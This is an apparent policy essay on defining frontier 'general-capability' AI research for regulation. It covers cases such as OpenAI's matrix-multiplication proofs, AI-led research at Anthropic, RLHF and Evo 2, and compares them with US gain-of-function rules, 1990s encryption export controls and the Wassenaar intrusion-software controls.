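OpenAI's results concern matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of AI training. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's AI proved on 2 October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and on 24 November that no lower exponent is possible.

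For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^3 is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, but that doesn't mean training would take a thousandth of the computation. The exponent describes only how the work grows with n, and leaves out a constant that multiplies the whole count.

OpenAI's October proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026) constructed one four weeks later in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and called it "galactic", meaning that its constants are enormous. If the constant were a trillion (an invented figure), the new method would beat the ordinary one only for matrices with more than 10^16 rows. Such a matrix would have over 10^32 entries, far more than any computer can store.

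The results therefore have no practical effect on training. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reaches the same conclusion about practical computing in general. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's kernel reduced training time without reducing the number of multiplications.

An official who judged by subject matter might still want to flag the proofs, because they describe faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, the central operation of AI. A test based on effects would classify them as mathematics. Someone could later find a version with a small constant factor. The November proof leaves plenty of room for one, since it shows only that 10,000-row matrices need at least 5 × 10^8 multiplications, one two-thousandth of the ordinary number. An official should reconsider the classification if a laboratory reports a saving on matrices of the size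 that models use.

Neither proof involves training a model, so there is no training compute for a compute test to measure. The result under the spending tests is less clear. OpenAI paid for the computing that produced the proofs, and if it was also trying out a new model, that cost could count as evaluation under the FRONTIER Act. Ball's draft would probably exclude the cost, unless OpenAI meant to use what it learned to improve the model.

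### Coding agents as research tools

A bank can use a coding agent to update its payment software, and an AI laboratory can use the same agent to write and run experiments on its next model. Selling the agent to the bank is ordinary business, but the laboratory's use of it may be an important part of general-capability R&D.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but does not yet have a system that can design its own successor. Its September 2026 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

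The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which lets the company rate far more work than people could review and repeat the measurement often. But a Claude model that rates Claude's work may share its weaknesses. The result also depends on how the rater distinguishes leading a task from helping with it. If many tasks are borderline, a slightly different instruction to the rater could change the estimate a lot.

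Anthropic's earlier evidence came from a staff survey, which METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, criticised in May. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation. Ratings by models avoid some of the problems with surveys, but a share of work still doesn't measure speed.

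If human time were the only limit on research, and the 26% of work that Claude leads took none of it, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much as before (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, since supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for chips.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

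METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, so a regulator would need the underlying records.

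A compute test covers the agent's training but captures little of the research it does afterwards. If an agent built on the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of code and notes, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The spending tests would count the cost if the laboratory recorded it as research. A content test has to be based on how a company uses the agent, because the bank and the laboratory use the same product. An inspector could start by checking the logs for which agents have access to training systems.

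The Washington think tank IFP similarly proposes that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. Above the threshold, companies would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications, serving customers or making AI research safer. That would work only if officials could recognise safety research, which is often difficult.

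### Safety research that makes models more useful

Learning from human feedback began largely as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a separate model to predict the answers. They then used those predictions to reward the AI. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

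OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used much the same method, and commercial demand for general-purpose models grew enormously after its release that November.

The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is below every current compute threshold, and far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. The FRONTIER Act would count the spending as fine-tuning. Under Ball's draft, the classification depends on whether officials think the aim was an obedient model or a broadly capable one, but the researchers wanted both.

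Testing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't settle the matter either. Human feedback at first made GPT-3 slightly worse on several standard benchmarks, an effect that OpenAI called an "alignment tax" and reduced by mixing in some of the original training. A regulator relying on such tests of general ability could have classed the project as ordinary work. Judged by users' preferences, however, the method improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger would have. The benchmarks missed this improvement because they used carefully prepared prompts, while users cared about how the model responded to plain requests.

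Critics have blamed research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for speeding up the race to build more capable AI. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that the research was still worth doing because other developers would have made much of the same progress anyway, and because safety researchers needed simple methods like RLHF before they could study harder problems. He may be right, but that is a reason to permit the research rather than to classify it as something other than frontier research. A regulator can accept that a project is good for safety and still require a report on how it affected capability.

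Evaluations raise the same question today. An automatic evaluation consists of tasks and a program that scores the model's attempts. A training environment for reinforcement learning has the same parts, but the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. A safety team could write 1,000 hacking tasks to find out whether a model is dangerous, and another team could use the same tasks and scoring program, unchanged, to train the next model.

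RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from 2024, is a good example of borderline work. Evaluators use it to learn how close AI is to automating AI research, and one of its tasks is to make a kernel run faster. A laboratory that trained a model on similar tasks would be teaching it to speed up kernels, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini.

Evaluation scores can shape a model without entering training directly, as when a laboratory tries ten training methods and keeps whichever scores best. This complicates drawing the line at the point where scores start to change the model. MIRI's treaty comes close to drawing it there, since the methods it restricts have to affect a trained model's parameters. An auditor could check for direct use by looking for the evaluation tasks in the training records.

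Rules that treat safety work favourably need a way to classify work that also improves capabilities. The California bill, for example, would require laboratories to report how much computing they use for safety and how much for capabilities, so it needs a category for training environments that teach a model to write secure code. That training makes the model's code safer and also makes the model a better programmer. If laboratories could choose the category, they would presumably choose safety.

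### Large models that do one kind of thing

Evo 2 is a model of DNA released in 2025 by the Arc Institute in California and its partners. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is two thirds of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3, which can write essays, programs and legal arguments. Evo 2 can predict whether a mutation is harmful and propose new genetic sequences, but it can't answer a question in English.

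MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would prohibit both models unless they had an exemption. The EU's guidelines and California's law each combine the compute count with a simple content test. The EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models applies only to models that generate language, images or video, so it separates the two. California's law counts only foundation models designed for general use as frontier models, so even a DNA model above 10^26 should fall outside it.

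Ball's spending test would also exclude Evo 2. The FRONTIER Act would count Evo 2's cost, but only for a developer that met the Act's other conditions.

A rule on general capability would leave out Evo 2, but a model that designs genetic sequences might help someone design a dangerous virus. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans and animals from the training data for that reason. The American outbound investment rule has a lower compute threshold for biological models, which would cover a Chinese equivalent of Evo 2. A separate threshold of this kind seems better than stretching the word "general" to cover biology.

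These definitions fit robotics less neatly. Nvidia trained its Cosmos models, which generate video of how physical scenes develop, to help engineers build robots and self-driving cars. The company used 10,000 chips for three months. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread over several models. The EU's guidelines could class the models as general-purpose because they generate video, although Nvidia built them for a fairly specific use. A model trained with the same amount of computing that only moved a robot's arm would not count as general-purpose.

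Under a content test, a regulator would have to judge whether learning to predict physical scenes also improves a model's other abilities, which is still an open question. A video model that can predict how a glass falls might become part of a general model that plans and reasons about the physical world, or it might remain a good simulator.

### Narrow training that becomes general

Some narrow fine-tuned models later become important to general ones. In February 2024 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath, a model with seven billion parameters whose name suggested applied work. The company trained an existing coding model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, which took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

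Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, nevertheless rose from about 49% to 55%. The paper also introduced a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. The model attempts each question several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. DeepSeek used that method a year later to train R1, its general reasoning model.

DeepSeekMath would have fallen below the American compute line by a factor of almost 5,000, and it surely cost far too little to trigger either spending test. A before-and-after test on general benchmarks would have given a warning, but it would not have separated the reinforcement-learning method, which mattered most later, from the rest of the data and training. The hospital software firm could apply the same test to its letter-writing model and would probably find no general improvement.

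### The features that decide most cases

These cases depend most often on whether the gain carries over to general models. Gains from learning from human feedback do, while those from Evo 2 and the hospital's tool do not, whatever their developers intended. Scale matters next, because a gain may appear only at model sizes nobody uses, or may be tiny at the sizes laboratories use. Who can use the gain seldom changes how the work is classified, but it affects how urgently a regulator should look at it.

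The classifications in this table are judgments, and some are close.

| Work | Carries over to general models? | At what scale? | Who can use it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's kernel | Yes | Very large runs, saving 1% | Mainly Google | Undecided |
| DeepGEMM | Yes | Runs the size of V3's | Anyone with suitable chips | General-capability R&D |
| Matrix multiplication proofs | Not in practice | Impossibly large matrices | Anyone, but to no benefit | Mathematics |
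| Coding agent at a bank | No | Ordinary software | The bank | Applied |
| Coding agent in a laboratory's training systems | Often | Small experiments and large runs | The laboratory | Usually general-capability R&D |
| Human feedback for GPT-3 | Yes | 175 billion parameters | Anyone, once published | General-capability R&D |
| Evaluation of hacking ability | If it guides training | Any | Whoever has the tasks | Undecided |
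| Evo 2 | The model doesn't, its design might | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Anyone who downloads it | Applied |
| DeepSeekMath | Yes | Seven billion parameters at first | Anyone | Undecided when published |

The classification of Gemini's kernel remains undecided because its gain is real and general but very small. If a regulator exempts every improvement of 1%, a laboratory can make 69 of them and halve its training time without reporting anything. But if the regulator exempts none, nearly every engineer who works on training software is doing regulated research. Adding up a laboratory's gains over a year would reveal the total, but not which projects to regulate.

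Whether an evaluation counts as frontier research depends on how someone uses it later, possibly at another company. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement-learning method couldn't be classified in February 2024 for a different reason, which is that nobody had shown it would work for a large general model. By the time DeepSeek-R1 showed that it did, the method had been public for almost a year.

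## Gain-of-function research: a category defined and redefined

American health officials have been trying since 2012 to classify experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. The controversy is about the small part of this work that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this to learn which mutations to watch for in nature and to help develop vaccines and drugs. The danger is that an altered pathogen escapes, or that somebody copies the method to make a weapon.

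The regulation of gain-of-function research is probably the closest precedent for a content test on AI research. Microbiologists routinely change what organisms can do. They make bacteria produce insulin, breed vaccine strains that multiply quickly, and adapt human viruses to infect mice so they can test drugs. A rule against every gain of function would stop most of this work, so officials have to pick out the dangerous experiments, which often use the same techniques as the harmless ones. An AI regulator has a similar problem, because the hospital software firm also changes what a model can do.

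The US government has changed its definition repeatedly.

| Version | Pathogens covered | Test for the research | Who screened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | Would have one of several listed effects | Funding agency |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | "Reasonably anticipated" to make the virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Funding agency |
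| 2017 framework | Potential pandemic pathogens | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced one | Funding agency |
| 2024 policy | A longer list, plus anything that could become a pandemic pathogen | "Reasonably anticipated", now with a definition | Researcher and institution |
| 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes | Funding agency |
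| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven | Researcher and institution |

### The ferret experiments and the 2014 pause

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets have respiratory systems similar to ours, so the result suggested that H5N1 could evolve to spread between people. But none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, and specialists disagreed about how dangerous it was. A federal advisory board first asked both groups to withhold their methods. It later voted to let Fouchier publish a revised paper, but its members split 12 to 6 even though they had the full results. Flu researchers meanwhile stopped such work voluntarily for about a year, as Akst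 recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

The first federal policy came out during that halt. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) describes its two-part test, which combined a list of 15 agents and toxins with a list of effects, such as greater lethality. Checking the first list took minutes, and only research on those agents and toxins needed the harder judgment about effects.

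In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and smallpox at its own laboratories, the government went further and stopped new funding for projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make certain viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The pause covered the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, both severe diseases, and all influenza viruses, including mild ones. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, applied the pause to its grants in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

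The word "mammals" immediately caused a problem for MERS research. MERS doesn't normally make mice ill, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice to test treatments. That makes it more harmful in a mammal, but may not make it more dangerous to people. Thomas Inglesby, a critic of some earlier virus experiments, thought it reasonable to let the coronavirus work resume, according to Clinical Leader (2014). Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a researcher, said her stop-work order covered surveillance of circulating flu viruses (KBIA, 2014), even though the pause was supposed to exempt studies of natural viruses.

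By December the NIH had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies (KRCU, 2014). The pause affected 21 projects, and Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that ten were eventually exempted. Exemptions were for research urgently needed for public health or national security, so an exempted study wasn't necessarily harmless. When the pause ended in December 2017, the NIH's director called the other 11 studies "probably obsolete".

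### Four reviews in seven years

The 2017 framework was much narrower. It covered research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if somebody has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development, which removed much of what had been wrongly included in 2014.

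The funding agency screened proposals and referred any that met the definition to a review group in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The group could look only at what the agency sent it, and its advice wasn't binding.

The review group considered four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the group. Two flu projects that had been subject to the 2014 pause went ahead in 2019 with changes. The group judged the enhancement work in the other two unacceptable as proposed, and the NIH didn't fund it. According to an earlier audit, however, the group accepted one of these two with extra precautions, and the researchers then switched to other methods. On either account, review changed all four projects.

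That audit was *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its main criticism was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The official examples mostly repeated the category's definition. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but the NIH institute that had made every referral had written its own guidance, telling staff to include a project if in doubt.

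Whether a project meets a "more likely than not" standard also depends on whether the official assesses experiments or grants. Suppose a project will make ten altered viruses, and each has a 10% chance of being more dangerous than its parent. No single virus meets the standard, but the chance that at least one is more dangerous is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the project as a whole does.

Four reviews is very few compared with the roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects on the 15 listed agents and toxins that NIH supported each year, according to agency officials cited in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). However, most work on a dangerous pathogen doesn't enhance it, so this comparison can't show how many projects NIH should have referred. GAO found in 2023 that HHS had no way of knowing that number.

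### Two disputed coronavirus projects

EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. During the pause, NIH staff flagged some of its planned experiments. The agency then decided that the pause didn't apply to them, relying largely on assurances from EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but it based its account on the agency's emails.

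The NIH later gave two reasons why the work also fell outside the 2017 framework. It said that the bat viruses weren't potential pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that they could infect people, and that it didn't expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. The first reason is awkward because the grant was meant to study the risk that such viruses would emerge in people. A definition that depends on what scientists already know about a pathogen can exclude the research that would show how dangerous it is.

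The NIH added a condition to the grant requiring EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 the NIH said that mice given one altered virus had become sicker than mice given the original, and that EcoHealth hadn't reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. The NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. The condition was far more precise than "reasonably anticipated", but the NIH still depended on the grantee to report when a virus exceeded the limit.

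The other dispute was about the baseline. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study that put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. Critics said the researchers had made Omicron more deadly, since it killed none of the mice, while the university said they had made the early strain less deadly, since it killed all of them. Both comparisons were correct, and the federal definitions didn't specify which parent strain to compare the hybrid with.

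The study also avoided federal review in two other ways. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and therefore didn't have to clear them with the NIH. A separate federal programme regulates listed pathogens no matter who pays for the research. In November 2021 officials had added hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus to that list, after an institution volunteered that it was planning such research. But as GAO explains, the Boston hybrid combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, so it wasn't on the list. Officials hadn't listed the COVID-19 virus itself because laboratories would then have had to report every patient sample that contained it.

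### From a list of pathogens to all of them

Congress had meanwhile ordered the White House science office to produce a single policy. The office's policy, published in May 2024, finally defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes that were possible but highly unlikely. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the public would get so little information about risky projects. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the policy as wider than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

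The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Several experts called the order's wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

The NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Huxiu (虎嗅网) article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The NIH probably suspended the tuberculosis projects because the order's list of outcomes includes making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, and tuberculosis researchers often breed resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works. The suspensions also stopped some antibody research.

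The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. ASPR says the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". The policy prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could also seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome may go ahead if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet that stricter definition.

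The difference between the ban and the review therefore depends on the meaning of "substantial risk", which the policy doesn't define. It does define having "the potential" for an outcome, using the same words that the 2024 policy used to define "reasonably anticipated". If experts put the chance of a dangerous result at 30%, the project plainly needs review, but the text doesn't make clear whether it is banned.

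The seven outcomes are also broad. One is a change in the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, which could describe the MERS mouse studies that officials exempted in 2014. Whether the policy bans such a study depends on the second half of the definition, harm to society. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh that harm against any help the research gives in developing vaccines and treatments. Two panels could agree on what an experiment would produce and still classify it differently because one expected more benefit. It would be clearer to decide first whether the research is in the category and then whether to allow it.

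Lipsitch was less impressed this time, saying the policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objected that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

### Who screens first

Under the 2017 framework, a funding agency faced little risk if it failed to refer a project, because nobody outside the agency routinely checked the proposals it hadn't referred. A referral delayed the project and might end in refusal. The agency also had an interest in the research, since it was considering funding it.

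Under the 2026 policy, the researcher decides first whether a project meets either definition and must state the answer in writing. The institution certifies the statement and the funding agency checks it. The independent board may also audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. If it picks them at random, a wrong statement has at least a 75% chance of not being audited. But a researcher or institution that fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, so a cautious university will probably declare some projects that meet neither definition.

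Privately funded research remains mostly outside the policy. An institution that takes federal money must report such work every year even if somebody else pays for it, while one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. In 2022 White House officials couldn't tell GAO how much of the research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded.

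The new system has hardly started. ASPR's list of reviews has no entries under the 2026 policy, and ASPR promises details of the board later. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the board exists and agencies have issued their guidance.

### Did the rules stop too much or too little?

Many scientists say that vague rules have discouraged useful work. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, quoted in Huxiu, thinks the 2026 policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Other critics say the rules let dangerous work through. Biosafety Now's *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act* calls the 2017 framework "toothless" and points to how few projects were reviewed under it.

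The evidence supports the scientists' view of the two suspensions. Officials eventually exempted ten of the 21 projects affected by the 2014 pause, seven of them within about two months, and even a critic of virus experiments agreed with the scientists about the mouse studies. The tuberculosis suspensions of 2025 look like a similar mistake, although a few of those projects may have deserved a closer look. There is much less evidence that researchers were deterred more widely. Nobody has counted the grant applications that researchers decided not to write, so that claim rests mostly on what scientists say.

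The critics are right that the 2017 framework had a serious gap, but it was not "toothless". The review group changed or blocked the risky part of every project it saw. The weakness came before that review, when the funder applied an undefined standard to its own proposals. GAO showed that dangerous projects could have escaped review, but not that any did. None of the literature examined for its 2026 report identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, one was convinced that COVID-19 had come from it, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

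The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework both used the phrase "reasonably anticipated", but the pause stopped too many projects and very few were reviewed under the framework. Some of the difference comes from the pathogens each policy covered and the exclusions it allowed. The rest probably comes from procedure, since the pause stopped work first and sorted out exceptions later, while the framework let work proceed unless the funder chose to refer it for review.

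### What this means for a test of AI research

An AI law could easily end up with similar wording, such as research "reasonably anticipated to improve general capability". The 2024 definition would be a good starting point, but the law would also have to say whether it applies to an experiment or to a programme of research. If a laboratory runs 100 small experiments, each with a 2% chance of producing a major improvement, no single experiment looks important, but the chance of at least one major improvement is about 87%. A duty to report should therefore apply to the programme. Otherwise, a laboratory could truthfully say that it did not expect a major improvement from any particular experiment.

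The law would also need a baseline for measuring gains, as would any rule based on compute-equivalent gain. A new training method might beat the laboratory's previous method but not a rival's, much as the Boston hybrid virus was deadlier than one parent strain but less deadly than the other.

A prediction at the start isn't enough, as DeepSeekMath's reinforcement-learning method shows. A condition like the one on EcoHealth's grant would help. The laboratory could begin without permission but would have to report any measured gain above a set figure. The regulator would also need a way to learn of the result other than the laboratory's own report.

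Regulators should exclude ordinary work before a restriction starts. In 2014, researchers had to stop and wait for exemptions, but the 2017 framework explicitly excluded surveillance and vaccine development. An AI law could similarly exclude fine-tuning that leaves a model's general abilities unchanged, which would exempt the hospital software firm. Under Article VIII of the MIRI treaty, by contrast, a researcher unsure whether their work was restricted would have to ask an international office.

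An AI regulator couldn't copy the way gain-of-function policies are enforced. Nearly all of them attach conditions to federal grants, but the leading AI laboratories fund their research with money from investors and customers. A similar AI policy would cover university groups, which seldom train frontier models, and miss the companies that do.

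## Encryption, hacking tools, nuclear data and whaling

Governments have also tried to regulate research that they don't pay for. American rules on encryption, hacking tools and nuclear weapons covered private companies, university staff and students. An international treaty restricted the whaling industry but exempted scientific research, and a court had to decide whether Japan's whaling qualified as research.

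### Encryption and the 40-bit line

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the simplest attack is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but needs 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key. American officials wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so key length was an obvious measure to use for a threshold.

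For decades the United States listed most encryption as a munition. In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption products to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's (later BIS) *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set the new terms, which depended heavily on whether a product had "key recovery", a feature that lets officials with legal authority read messages without the user's cooperation.

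| Product | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software, up to 40 bits | Pass a single review, which could take seven days |
| Up to 56 bits, without key recovery | Commit to building or marketing key-recovery products, and renew permission every six months until the end of 1998 |
| Any length, with key recovery | Pass a single review and name an approved keeper of the keys |
| Everything else | Get a licence for every country except Canada |

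Key length is as easy to measure as training compute, but a key-length limit is far easier to cross. Training a model above 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the chip prices used earlier, whereas a programmer can often lengthen a key by changing a few lines of code. The limit also became outdated as computers got faster, and banks and shops needed keys above it just to stay as safe as before. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, demonstrated a machine costing less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

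American companies adapted by selling weaker encryption abroad, while foreign competitors could offer strong encryption. Export officials normally consider whether buyers can get a similar product elsewhere, but Clinton exempted encryption from that test. Some of the weaker encryption outlasted the export rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade keys.

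The rule also exempted printed source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but required a licence for the same code on a disk. Volunteers in Europe scanned printed books containing the code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and released a version that anyone abroad could use. The Bureau of Export Administration had foreseen this and reserved the option to control printed code that a computer could scan.

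### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls after encountering them as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had noticed that the controls covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system. The code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one.

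The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code and a set of instructions in English, and even to publish his academic paper. Three years later, after he had sued, the department said the paper had never needed a licence.

In May 1999, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The government had argued that it controlled the code because of what the code did, not because of the ideas in it. The majority replied that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that a practical function doesn't remove constitutional protection.

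The licensing procedure weakened the government's case. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific criteria. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit held that these rules unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication.

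The precedent is limited. The panel took no position on compiled code, the form that a computer runs, and The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion later that year. In April 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court has never decided the matter.

An AI training method can be as short as Snuffle, so a law requiring a licence to publish one would probably face the same challenge. A duty to report large training runs would be easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Bernstein's point about hash functions would also apply to a rule that covered AI training environments but not evaluations, since a developer can easily turn an evaluation into a training environment.

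The controls had begun to loosen before the ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in 1998 and retreated from its key-recovery demands. That December the Bureau of Export Administration allowed any key length for several industries. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) extended this to nearly all private users abroad, usually after a technical review. Developers of open-source code only had to email the code or its web address. Sales of most other products to foreign governments still required a licence, and embargoed countries remained off limits.

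The government therefore kept its broad definition of encryption but made the consequences much lighter. The fix was sensible, but companies had already spent years building two versions of their products.

### Hacking tools and defensive research

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology. Each state then controls the listed items under its own law. In 2013 the group added an entry on "intrusion software". According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the entry was aimed at the spyware that governments use against people's phones and computers.

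Intrusion software is software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

This describes spyware well, but it also describes the small demonstrations that security researchers write to prove a flaw is real, because those have to defeat the same protections to be convincing.

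The entry controlled the systems used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology "required" to develop that software, but not the software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule, explained that this technology included unpublished research on computers' weaknesses and how to exploit them. The draft also covered some penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. Exports to any country except Canada would have needed a licence. Officials would normally have refused one for tools that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

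Under the draft, a researcher in Boston who found such a flaw in a German company's software would probably have needed a licence to send the company an unpublished explanation of how to exploit it. She might have needed another to discuss it with a foreign colleague in her own laboratory, because of the deemed-export rule. Criminals who had found the same flaw would have ignored the licensing requirements.

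The draft drew almost 300 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called its language overbroad and vague, and thought the bureau's published answers to common questions hadn't fixed either problem. Others warned that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. The bureau had admitted in the draft that it didn't know what effect the rule would have.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports that another entry in the same draft received far fewer comments. This entry covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, but only if they worked on a very large network and performed all five listed functions, including searching by a person's name or address and mapping who knew whom. Systems designed for marketing or for managing network quality were exempt. Because a manufacturer could avoid this definition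 by removing one function, the draft also forbade selling the parts separately if the seller knew that a buyer would combine them. The narrower definition surely helped reduce the number of comments, though part of the difference may be that fewer companies make such systems.

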